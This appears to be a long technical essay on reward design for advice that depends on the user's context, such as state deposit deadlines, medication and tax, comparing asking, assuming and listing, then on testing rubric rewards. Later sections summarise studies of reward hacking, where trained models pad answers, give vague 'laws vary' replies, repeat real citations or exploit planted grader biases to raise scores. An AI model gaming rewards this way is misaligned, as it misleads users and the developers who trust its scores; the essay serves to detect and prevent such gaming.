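The medical results may not apply to conditional answers, because a medical response could often earn points just by naming a disease, whereas a branch with the wrong deadline earns nothing however many states it names. The paper's results on science questions are a closer match. Those criteria required results, such as a correctly derived energy, and just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. Appropriateness on a broader set of criteria still fell by 11.2 points under additive scoring, because adding correct material that no criterion required raised the reward by 10.8. A list of correct but irrelevant deadlines is the same sort of material. But additive scoring raised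 appropriateness by 16.0 points in creative and practical writing, so rewarding coverage isn't always harmful.

If the inference holds, the developer should make each branch a group. The Texas group might require both the 30-day deadline and the rule about a written forwarding address, and give no credit for only one. Grouping alone doesn't check that a response links each deadline to the right state. If the two criteria in a group are "mentions Texas" and "mentions 30 days", a response that says "in California, Texas and New York the deadline is 14, 21 or 30 days" meets both. The developer still has to merge the two into one criterion, as in the earlier Texas rubric.

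A failure clause can deal with contradictions. A model that isn't sure about Texas might write "30 days, although some landlords have 21" so that one of the numbers is right. The clause would cancel the credit for the Texas branch if the response gives a second deadline for the same situation.

Putting all the branches into one large group makes the reward too strict. With the invented accuracies from before (95% for California, 80% for Texas and 70% for New York), and assuming independent mistakes, the model gets all three right in 53% of its responses. With fifty states at 95% each, it gets them all right in 8%. More than half of its groups of eight responses would then contain no perfect list, so every response in those groups would earn 0. Something similar happened when the researchers merged each medical rubric into a single group. About two thirds of the response groups had identical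 rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

Grouping facts within a branch can slow learning in the same way. If the model mentions the forwarding address in only 10% of its Texas answers, a correct deadline earns the branch's points only 10% of the time. The developer should group only the facts whose omission would mislead a tenant.

### A conditional answer about court jurisdiction

In law, a grader may check the conclusion and miss the condition it depends on. In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide which courts could hear 60 invented cross-border disputes, mostly under EU rules. An automatic check compared each decision with a reference on four points: the conclusion, the main type of jurisdiction, the provisions cited, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the conclusion was conditional.

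In one case, a French consumer bought furniture online from a Dutch trader and separately confirmed a clause choosing the courts of Amsterdam. In one answer, the Amsterdam courts had jurisdiction because the trader was based in the Netherlands. This answer passed the automatic check, but legal experts rejected it because it confused the courts of a country with those of a particular city. The conclusion of another answer depended on the consumer rules and on whether the clause met the legal requirements for such agreements. The experts found it "conditionally acceptable", noting that confirming a clause separately doesn't automatically make it valid.

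The experts rejected the first answer for a specific legal error, so they might have accepted an unconditional answer with sound reasoning. They also reviewed only three answers. The third, from a case about a defendant in China, by contrast had an acceptable explanation but marked its conclusion as conditional where the reference had not.

Together, the three answers suggest that a flag is a poor thing to reward, because a model can learn to set it, or to add "if" throughout its answers, without finding the condition that matters. The grader should check the condition as part of the branch, just as it checks that 30 days is paired with Texas.

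### Long lists, buried branches and "laws vary"

The simplest way to game a reward for branches is to list every branch, even those the user has ruled out. If a tenant says her flat is in Austin, she needs only the Texas branch. The answer "Texas, 30 days" then has an F1 of 1.0, while an answer with all three states scores 0.5 and a correct list of all fifty scores 0.04. F1 penalizes the extra branches only if the developer sets the needed branches for each message. For "my flat in Kansas City", they are Missouri and Kansas, because each state has a Kansas City. If the developer instead stores the same three branches with every version of the deposit question, the tenant in Austin gets the wrong ranking, with 0.5 for the Texas answer and 1.0 for the three-state answer.

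Some users do want every conditional answer, such as a manager with flats in all fifty states who asks for the deadline in each. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar exception in ResearchQA, a test of questions about academic literature, where additive scoring beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1 because the aim was broad coverage.

F1 also doesn't depend on order, so a response can score well even when the branch most users need comes last. In one of the paper's medical examples, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. A developer can give credit only for branches near the start of the response, or require the most common ones to come first. A limit on total length is less reliable, because shorter responses helped little in the medical experiment.

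Another option is to have a second language model read the response for one tenant at a time. The developer tells the model that the flat is in Texas, asks what deadline the response gives, and checks whether the answer is 30 days. A response that says "14, 21 or 30 days" fails because the model can't tell which number applies. However, a model can easily find Texas on line 43 of a list, so this check doesn't catch responses that bury the right deadline where a tenant might miss it.

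A model can also avoid the branches by writing "Laws vary by state, so check your local rules." This is true but doesn't help someone who wanted a number. It gets an F1 of 0, but a rubric may give it some credit. Suppose one criterion gives 1 point out of 10 for saying that the deadline depends on the state. If four responses in a group say only that and the other four give a wrong deadline without that warning, the rewards are 0.1 and 0. GRPO scales up even this small gap, so the vague responses get an advantage of +1, the same as if they had received the full reward. The 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues give to well-formed answers with no match could have the same effect when the rest of the group gets 0.

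A vague answer such as "laws vary" is better than a wrong deadline, so it should score higher. ConRub-Med's labels use a sensible order, with a correct branch above 0, a vague answer at 0 and a wrong branch below 0. The medical equivalent of "laws vary" is "it depends on your health, so ask your doctor", which the grader should treat as a missing branch for the question about lisinopril. To earn credit, the response has to state the condition and what follows from it, for example that someone who is or might be pregnant shouldn't start the tablets before speaking to a doctor.

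## Choosing between asking, assuming and listing

A model that doesn't know the tenant's state can assume one, ask for it, or list the deadlines. Each choice needs its own safeguards against gaming, but a developer has to score all three on the same scale to choose between them. The tenant cares about whether she ends up with the right deadline and how much effort it took.

Without such a reward, models nearly always answer directly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models typically did so more than 95% of the time, even though they could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

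### One scale for every response

Suppose that a correct deadline is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one that she relies on is worth −1, and no deadline is worth 0. Asking for the state subtracts 0.1 because the user has to write another message. Of the users asked, 80% reply. Each branch after the first subtracts 0.05 because it adds reading. These figures are invented, as are the earlier shares of users (50% in California, 30% in Texas, 20% in New York). Suppose also, for now, that the model can give all three deadlines correctly.

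| Response | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "21 days" | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 | 0 |
| "In California, 21 days" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
| "Which state?", then the deadline | 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.7 |
| All three states, each with its deadline | 1 − 2 × 0.05 | 0.9 |

The second row assumes that every Texan and New Yorker notices that the answer isn't for them. If none of them noticed, the second row would be worth 0, like the first.

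Listing wins because there are only three branches. A list of six is worth 0.75, a list of seven is worth 0.7, the same as asking, and a list of eight is worth 0.65. With other figures, listing and asking tie at

number of branches = 1 + (1 − reply rate + cost of asking) / cost of an extra branch

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule behind the earlier penalty for questions, which is to ask only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. The improvement depends on what the model would otherwise do. Compared with a bare "21 days", asking raises the expected outcome from 0 to 0.8. Compared with the three-branch list, asking can only raise the outcome from 0.9 to 1, even if the user is certain to reply, and the penalty cancels that gain. In the paper's experiments, the model had to choose one thing, such as a diagnosis or a flight, so it couldn't give a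 list. A developer who applies the rule to advice should include listing among the alternatives to asking, or the model will ask tenants for facts it doesn't need.

The model can also combine an answer with a question, as in "In California, 21 days. If you rent somewhere else, which state is it?" Half the users get their answer immediately, and the other half get the score for asking, 0.7, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. That is slightly worse than the three-branch list, equal to a list of four, and better than any longer list. The combination works well when one context covers a large share of users and the rest notice that they have to reply.

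### Who replies, and what a question costs

The reply rate makes a large difference.

| Users who reply | Value of asking | Branches at which a list ties with asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 13 |
| 10% | 0 | 21 |

People may reply to a chatbot's questions whether it asks them before or after answering, but they can miss questions placed inside a long answer. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people use Google's experimental chatbots for their own health questions. In the first study, one version answered before asking anything, and another asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Nine of the ten participants replied to the first version's questions, and all ten replied to the second's. In the next study, the answers were longer and sometimes had questions in the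 middle. Only one participant in ten answered a question directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as things to think about.

These samples are tiny, and the people who ignored the questions had at least received an answer. But the samples suggest that the reply rate depends a lot on how the model asks. A message that contains only "Which state was the flat in?" will probably get more replies than the same question under six paragraphs about deposits.

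People may also not mind waiting for an answer. Eight of the ten people in the first study preferred the version that asked before answering. In the last study, 130 people used both a question-asking chatbot and an ordinary one, in random order. They preferred the question-asking one for helpfulness and fit with their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would use next time. The question-asking chatbot also had a different screen layout, which may explain some of the difference. None of the studies checked whether people ended up with correct information, so they can suggest whether users mind being asked questions, but not whether asking makes the answers more accurate.

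Users may have the missing fact and not know that it matters. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes someone who asked how to lower a lab test result and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. Sayres and colleagues also describe research in which language models did well on medical scenarios when given the full text. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, success at identifying the condition fell by more than half, to the level of people who had no model. Much of the gap came from people's difficulty providing the necessary details. This strengthens the case for asking, or at least for listing the facts that matter.

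*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops held in 2023 with 20 legal experts, who discussed realistic questions from the public and chose among ways for a chatbot to respond. A bare content warning got no votes and recommending specific actions got few, so most votes went to options in between. Some of the experts wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, much as a lawyer does in a first meeting. One said that users wouldn't want a chatbot to "vomit a whole lot of knowledge", which is a good reason to avoid long lists.

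The experts also worried about what users would reveal. A conversation with a chatbot generally lacks the legal protection of one with a lawyer, so an opponent or prosecutor may be able to obtain it. In a newer audit by Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, practising attorneys reviewed chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. They found the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts, but sometimes asked for sensitive ones the advice didn't require.

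The penalty for asking a question should therefore depend on the fact requested. A tenant loses almost nothing by naming a state. If the penalty for asking about someone's immigration status is 0.4 instead of 0.1 (again an invented figure), asking is worth 0.4, and a list of up to thirteen branches is at least as good. A list lets users find the branch that applies to them without revealing which one it is.

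Asking about every ambiguity is also a poor policy. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions, with and without an instruction to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity. The instruction cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and final accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%.

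That comparison makes assuming look better than it would be in real life, because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption and a mistake only added another turn. In practice, a Texan who reads "21 days" usually can't tell that it is wrong.

### How much harm a wrong answer does

So far, we have assumed that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. But a landlord who could forfeit the deposit has more to lose from a wrong answer, so the next table compares a harm of 1 with a harm of 4.

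| Response | Harm of 1 | Harm of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "21 days" | 0 | −1.5 |
| "In California, 21 days", and all others notice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "In California, 21 days", and 60% of others notice | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| "Which state?", then the deadline | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Three branches, and everyone reads the right one | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Three branches, and 5% rely on the wrong one | 0.8 | 0.65 |

As the harm grows, the responses that leave some users with the wrong deadline lose value, and the other responses keep the same value. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) likewise predicts that when people decide whether to ask a clarifying question, uncertainty should matter most if mistakes are serious. The last row also shows that a small risk of users misreading the list can make asking better than listing. Nobody seems to have measured how often people read the wrong line of a list like this one.

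Dong and colleagues tested whether a model following their rule would ask more questions when more was at stake. It had to guess an animal for a reward of 1 or diagnose a disease for a reward of 10, and each question deducted 0.05 points in both tasks. In the disease task, it kept asking after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The rule was less reliable when the deduction was larger. At 0.2 points per question, the model lost 0.96 points on average, while a model that never asked questions would have scored 0. The rule uses the model's estimates of how likely each possibility is, and those were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

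Harm also depends on whether the user relies on the answer, and clarifying questions can affect whether they do. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 people to judge an AI assistant's recommendations on everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions in each conversation. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of every three recommendations, so that it broke one of the stated requirements.

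| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged, no questions first | Accepted unchanged, after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Contains a mistake | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81). They accepted a mistake more often when it was in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). If the same happens with legal advice, a tenant who has answered "Texas" will be less likely to question a wrong Texas deadline.

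The extra trust can still be worth having. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, an accepted correct answer is worth 1, and an answer the user doesn't accept is worth 0. Asking then adds 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 because users accept more correct answers, and loses 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.026 times the harm of an accepted wrong answer because they also accept more wrong ones. The loss is larger than the gain only if that harm is above about 4.6. This is a rough guide, because the decisions were hypothetical and people sometimes rejected a correct recommendation because they preferred another option.

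### When the model may not know the answer

Finding out the user's state doesn't help if the model then gives the wrong deadline. An answer that is right with probability a is worth

a − harm × (1 − a)

The break-even accuracy is 50% with a harm of 1 and 80% with a harm of 4, as with the penalties for wrong branches. The next table uses the same invented accuracies as earlier sections (95% for California, 80% for Texas and 70% for New York) and the same assumption that everyone notices which state an answer is for.

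| Response | Always accurate, harm of 1 | Earlier accuracies, harm of 1 | Earlier accuracies, harm of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's deadline only | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Ask for the state | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| List all three | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

In the last column, the average value of an answer is 0 for Texas and −0.5 for New York. The best response gives California's deadline and tells everyone else to check their state's official site. Asking does badly because it takes the user's time to get a fact the model can't use well. If the model can search for the statute, it should do that first, since better accuracy raises the value of both asking and listing.

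### Deposits, patients and tax years

Deposit deadlines suit a list because they have few distinct answers. A list with a separate line for each of the fifty states would be worth −1.45, but states with the same deadline can share a line. Six lines covering the whole country would be worth up to 0.75, although a line naming twenty states takes longer to read than one naming a single state.

Personal facts are different because each one multiplies the number of possible cases. Four yes-or-no facts about a patient give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In the table, each fact the model asks for carries a penalty of 0.1, and 80% of patients are assumed to still answer every question.

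| Yes-or-no facts | Branches | Value of listing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Asking is the best choice when the answer depends on four or more facts, but only if people will answer that many questions. If 65% answered all four, asking and listing would be worth the same. Four yes-or-no facts make sixteen combinations, but some of these may share an answer. Suppose a patient asks whether to start lisinopril, and the four facts are pregnancy, kidney disease, a past reaction to similar drugs and other medicines. If a yes to any of them means "speak to your doctor before starting", there are only two branches, and listing is worth 0.95. If the patient's doctor wants to know which dose to start with, the combinations matter more and asking is the better choice.

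A tax answer may depend only on the date. If a single filer asks about the standard deduction in October 2026, the answer needs only two branches, one for each likely tax year. Listing both is worth 0.95, and asking for the year is worth 0.7. If the filing status is also missing, three statuses and two years make six branches, worth 0.75, while asking for both facts is worth 0.6. If the answer also depends on whether the taxpayer is at least 65, and that is missing too, there are at least twelve branches, worth 0.45 or less. Asking for all three facts is slightly better, at 0.5.

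### Urgent advice and answers that rarely change

In an emergency, the model should give urgent advice before asking questions. Someone who writes that his blood pressure is 190/125 and his chest hurts needs to call an ambulance, whichever country he is in and whatever medicines he takes. If the model doesn't know the country, it can say "call your local emergency number now" instead of guessing the number. Suppose that advice is worth 1 immediately but 0.5 after an exchange of messages. Asking first is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3. Similarly, if a tenant has an eviction hearing tomorrow, the model should first tell her to attend, then ask about her lease.

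A question is also pointless if every likely reply leads to the same answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that the information in a reply can't be worth more than zero if the reply wouldn't change what the assistant believes, is allowed to do or would do next. For example, asking a taxpayer which state she lives in before giving the federal standard deduction lowers the value of the response from 1 to 0.7. The US-bias test by Ceron and colleagues allows for this by passing answers whose content is the same everywhere, such as those about mathematics or biology.

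Rare contexts need more care. Suppose 2% of the people who ask about lisinopril are pregnant (an invented figure) and that one general answer is right for everyone else. Leaving out pregnancy is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × harm, and adding a line about it is worth 0.95. If a mistake did no more harm than a right answer does good, leaving the line out would be slightly better. Once the harm is above 1.5, the line is worth including, and an injury to a fetus is far worse than that. In general, a context deserves its own line if

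share of users × (1 + harm) > cost of an extra branch

With a harm of 50, even a context that applies to one user in a thousand is worth a line.

### When the user can't supply the fact

The reply rate should count only replies the model can use. If 80% of patients answer a question about their kidneys but half of those say they don't know, asking is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. It is better to give both branches, explain that a blood test can show which one applies, and say what to do until then.

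A simulated user has to distinguish "I don't know" from "I don't mind". When the model asks about something for which the user has no stored preference, Dutta and colleagues' simulator replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment." That works for their tasks, which include drawing charts from data, because any reasonable choice is acceptable where the user has no preference. The same reply would be wrong for a patient who doesn't know whether her kidneys are healthy, because she hasn't agreed to let the model guess.

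### A reward for the outcome

The same values can serve as a training reward. The developer gives each training question a hidden context, such as Texas in October 2026 with a forwarding address already sent. A simulated user has that context and replies to clarifying questions about as often as real users do. At the end, the grader works out which answer a person in that context would take from the conversation and compares it with the matching branch of the reference. The reward is

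reward = outcome − 0.1 × facts requested − 0.05 × extra branches

The outcome is scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer, and minus the harm for a wrong answer that the user relies on. Asking, stating an assumption and listing branches earn no points in themselves. The model can use any of these forms, and each earns on average what it is worth to users. With the figures in the first table, training would favour the three-branch list for the deposit question, and asking when the answer depends on four facts about a patient.

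The developer has to decide how harmful a wrong answer to each question would be, ideally with a lawyer or doctor, and estimate how many people notice an assumption that doesn't fit them. That estimate can only come from a study with real people, because a language model acting as the reader would probably detect an assumption like "in California" every time.

Every training question needs a context that is hidden from the model and includes the facts the user doesn't know. Old conversations often lack this context. For example, a developer who has only the message "How long does my landlord have?" can't tell whether the answer "30 days" helped that tenant. The developer can invent a context for the message, or take a complete question and delete some of its facts. As with clarifying questions, the contexts should vary among the conversations that training compares, or lucky guesses will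 score best.

The developer also needs a defensible estimate of how users are distributed, because the hidden contexts must occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose the developer believes that 95% of the tenants are in California, but the true share is 50%. The answer "In California, 21 days" then appears to be worth 0.95, so training favours it over the list, which is worth 0.9, even though the California answer is actually worth only 0.5.

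The developer can estimate each state's share of users from those who name their state, but they may differ from those who don't. People in large states might be more likely to leave it out, and people who have recently moved might be more likely to mention it. Public figures on how many renters live in each state give a second estimate, though renters who use the chatbot may not be typical either. The developer can calculate the values under both estimates. If the model knows all three deadlines, asking is worth 0.7 and listing 0.9 whatever the shares are, so the estimate matters mainly when the model assumes a state or leaves one out. If the two estimates disagree about whether assuming California is best, it is safer to set the shares so that the model learns to list or ask.

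## Testing the reward for gaming

A developer can find many flaws in a reward before training starts by writing bad answers and checking that they score badly. Other flaws appear only after a model has made thousands of attempts to raise its score, so the developer also has to test during and after training.

### Altered answers

The first test grades a good answer and a copy with one change that leaves the user worse off. The table shows the rewards the previous section's formula should give, using a harm of 1 and the same invented user shares and costs.

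| Question | Original answer | Altered answer | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, flat in Austin | "In Texas, 30 days" | "In Texas, 21 days" | 1 | −1 |
| Deposit, no state named | "In Texas, 30 days" | "30 days" | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2025 standard deduction for a single filer, asked in October 2026 | "$15,750" | "$15,000" | 1 | −1 |
| Deposit, flat in Austin | "In Texas, 30 days" | Adds California's 21 days | 1 | 0.95 |
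| Deposit, flat in Austin | "In Texas, 30 days" | Asks which state first | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pregnant patient asks about starting lisinopril | "Not before you speak to your doctor" | "A reasonable first choice" | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, if the hidden context is Texas, "30 days" earns a reward of 1 with or without the state's name. The reward falls only when the developer grades both versions against all three states and averages the results.

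Each alteration should be as small as possible, so that the developer knows what the grader missed. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a language model alter legal material, for example by shifting an effective date or changing who a provision covers. These kinds of alteration are useful for testing a grader, and changing only the date is ideal. However, the prompt forbids changing only a date or a name, because it is meant to produce material that misleads a reader.

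*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) has examples the developer can copy. In one, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating is told, "You generally have 30 days to file a housing claim." This answer fails because it gives the same deadline everywhere. A refusal to discuss housing law also fails, but it passes four of the five checks, so the developer should include refusals among the altered answers. Another example presents an overruled legal standard as current law. A grader can easily miss this error because the standard is real and the answer describes it correctly.

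Rewording an answer or adding a correct and relevant detail shouldn't lower the reward. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a language model as a grader on questions about Korean statutes, and the model agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It sometimes wrongly passed vague answers that didn't name the required government body, and it tended to mark down answers that were more specific than a short official reference. For the deposit question, the developer should check that adding Texas's rule about a forwarding address doesn't lower the score.

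### Points for content that isn't there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points a grader gives a response that lacks the required information or action. In one example, someone who has had a stent fitted asks how often they should be checked and whether that depends on the region. To earn the points, the model has to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Similarly, a response that says only "the deadline depends on your state" could earn the points for asking which state.

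To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When the edit instead removed only the general statements, they gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time. A developer can run the same test on the deposit question by deleting "30 days" from the Texas branch and keeping everything around it.

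Giving credit to vague answers can train the model to prefer them over useful questions. Suppose four responses in a group ask which state the tenant is in and four say only that the deadline depends on the state. If the grader gives all eight the same credit and the vague responses also get 0.1 for a friendly tone, GRPO gives the vague responses an advantage of +1 and the useful questions −1.

MetaRubric's grader gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The grader uses only the lowest of the three. Training also pairs each question with a version in which one fact differs, such as a patient's age, and each version has its own rubric. A developer could pair a question about a flat in Austin with the same question about a flat in San Diego.

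In tests on three small models, MetaRubric's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than that of GRPO with a fixed rubric. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. For one model, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation scored slightly higher on these conversations than MetaRubric (13.28 against 13.02). Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so such small differences could be chance.

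Taking the lowest score would catch "laws vary by state", because the content score would be 0. It would catch "In Texas, 21 days" only if the grader had the Texas rule, since that answer contains a deadline.

### Which flaw the model will find first

These tests may reveal more flaws than a developer can fix at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a model will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

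exposure = responses per training step × share with the flaw × share of those that the grader accepts

Researchers taught a small maths model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", at different rates. They then trained it with GRPO against seven graders. The model exploited at least one of these kinds of answer in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. Picking the kind that the grader accepted most often would have correctly predicted the first one exploited in 6 of the 12 runs.

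The next table applies the formula to the deposit question, with invented rates and 256 responses per step.

| Flaw | Share of responses | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Texas, gives 21 days | 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Says only that laws vary | 3% | 60% | 4.6 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The developer should fix the second flaw first, though it is neither the most common nor the one the grader accepts most readily, and then measure again. Exposure predicts only the first flaw to dominate, and in several runs another later replaced it.

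In the main runs, the model exploited flaws only on hard questions, where a worthless answer that was accepted was often the only one in its group to receive any reward. If advice works the same way, gaming will start on questions about the states whose law the model gets wrong most often. But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws because the original model almost never produced them, so their experiment doesn't show how often gaming starts when no flaws are planted.

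### Warning signs during training

Once training begins, a rising reward can mean better advice or more gaming. Four other measures help to tell them apart.

| Measure | Healthy reading | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions when the prompt is complete | Close to 0 | A steady rise, as with AskBench's reward |
| Branches per answer when the prompt names the state | 1 | More branches as training goes on |
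| Spread of assumed states when the prompt has clues | Matches the users' real states | One state takes over |
| Length | Levels off | Keeps growing towards the limit |

The developer can measure the spread as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the invented user shares, this is 1 / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 2.6, equivalent to an even spread over 2.6 states. If 90% of answers assume California, 6% Texas and 4% New York, it falls to 1.2. The developer should calculate it separately for each language, because Wang and Suresh found that the language of a prompt influences which country's rules a model assumes. For prompts without clues, a fall isn't necessarily a problem, since the developer may have chosen California as the default.

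The closest legal experiment, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), shows that rewarding length can go badly wrong. It trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right, and tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
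| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the required final line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, because they didn't test it with a higher limit. The last accuracy figure is based on only about 35 answers. No developer would use this reward alone, but a rubric that gives points for citing a statute or sounding professional shares some of its components.

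Models can also game a reward for genuine citations. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the reward was the share of citations that referred to real statutes, and a model trained on it learned to repeat the real ones. For example, a response that cites two real provisions and one invented one would score 0.67. Citing one of the real provisions seven more times would raise the score to 0.9 without improving the advice. Counting each provision only once would remove that incentive. No published experiment seems to have tested how models game a reward for tax advice.

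### Checking the grader against a stronger panel

If the reward rises while advice gets worse, the grader or the rubric may be at fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to a sample of responses. The researchers then calculated how much of the newly earned credit all three panel models rejected.

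| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The graders' most common mistake, at 32.9% of more than 53,000 cases, was to mark a criterion with several requirements as met when the response met only some of them. Legal rewards are prone to this mistake when they use merged criteria such as "gives 30 days as the Texas deadline". The developer should therefore test each merged criterion with two altered answers, one with only the state and one with only the number. Another 21.1% of the mistakes came from checking only whether the response was on the right topic.

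To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent.

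For the deposit question, the panel would catch a grader that accepts "Texas" without a deadline, but not a bad reference. If the rubric gives 21 days for everyone, every panel member will accept 21 days for a Texan. The comparison without a rubric could reveal the mistake, as long as the judges know where the tenant lives and what Texas law requires.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that doesn't need the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to give the same answers without the rubric. This gap closes as the model learns the rubric's criteria. The signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and showed when training with the weak grader had stopped helping. But the gap will also close if the model learns a wrong answer from a bad rubric, such as telling Texans "21 days".

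### Planting a bias in the grader

A developer can check whether these warning signs work by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained particular words, a blessing or praise for itself, or used a certain format. They trained a 4-billion-weight model with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, the exploitation began at step 68 for blessings, 91 for the particular words and 460 for self-praise. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

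The model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Good legal answers often name a state, so if a grader over-rewards answers that contain "under Texas law", a model will probably exploit that early. The developer could add a small bonus for that phrase in a trial run and see which of the warning signs appear.

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to find the training step at which gaming began. Their best AI agent compared responses from early and late in training and was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases, even when given the scores. A developer reading samples by hand should therefore compare early and late answers to the same question. All six runs in this comparison contained gaming, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Tests with planted flaws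 also give the developer no information about flaws that nobody thought to plant.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent gaming by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only when that criterion is kept. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

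GPT-4o-mini graded the models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, checked them every 20 steps. When no grading criteria were dropped, Claude's score for the 8-billion-weight model on difficult HealthBench conversations peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on these conversations and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, but dropping 60% gave worse results than dropping none.

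The largest medical gain was on criteria about context, where the share that the stronger grader accepted rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. This gain may not be typical, because the share rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and nearly every result comes from a single run.

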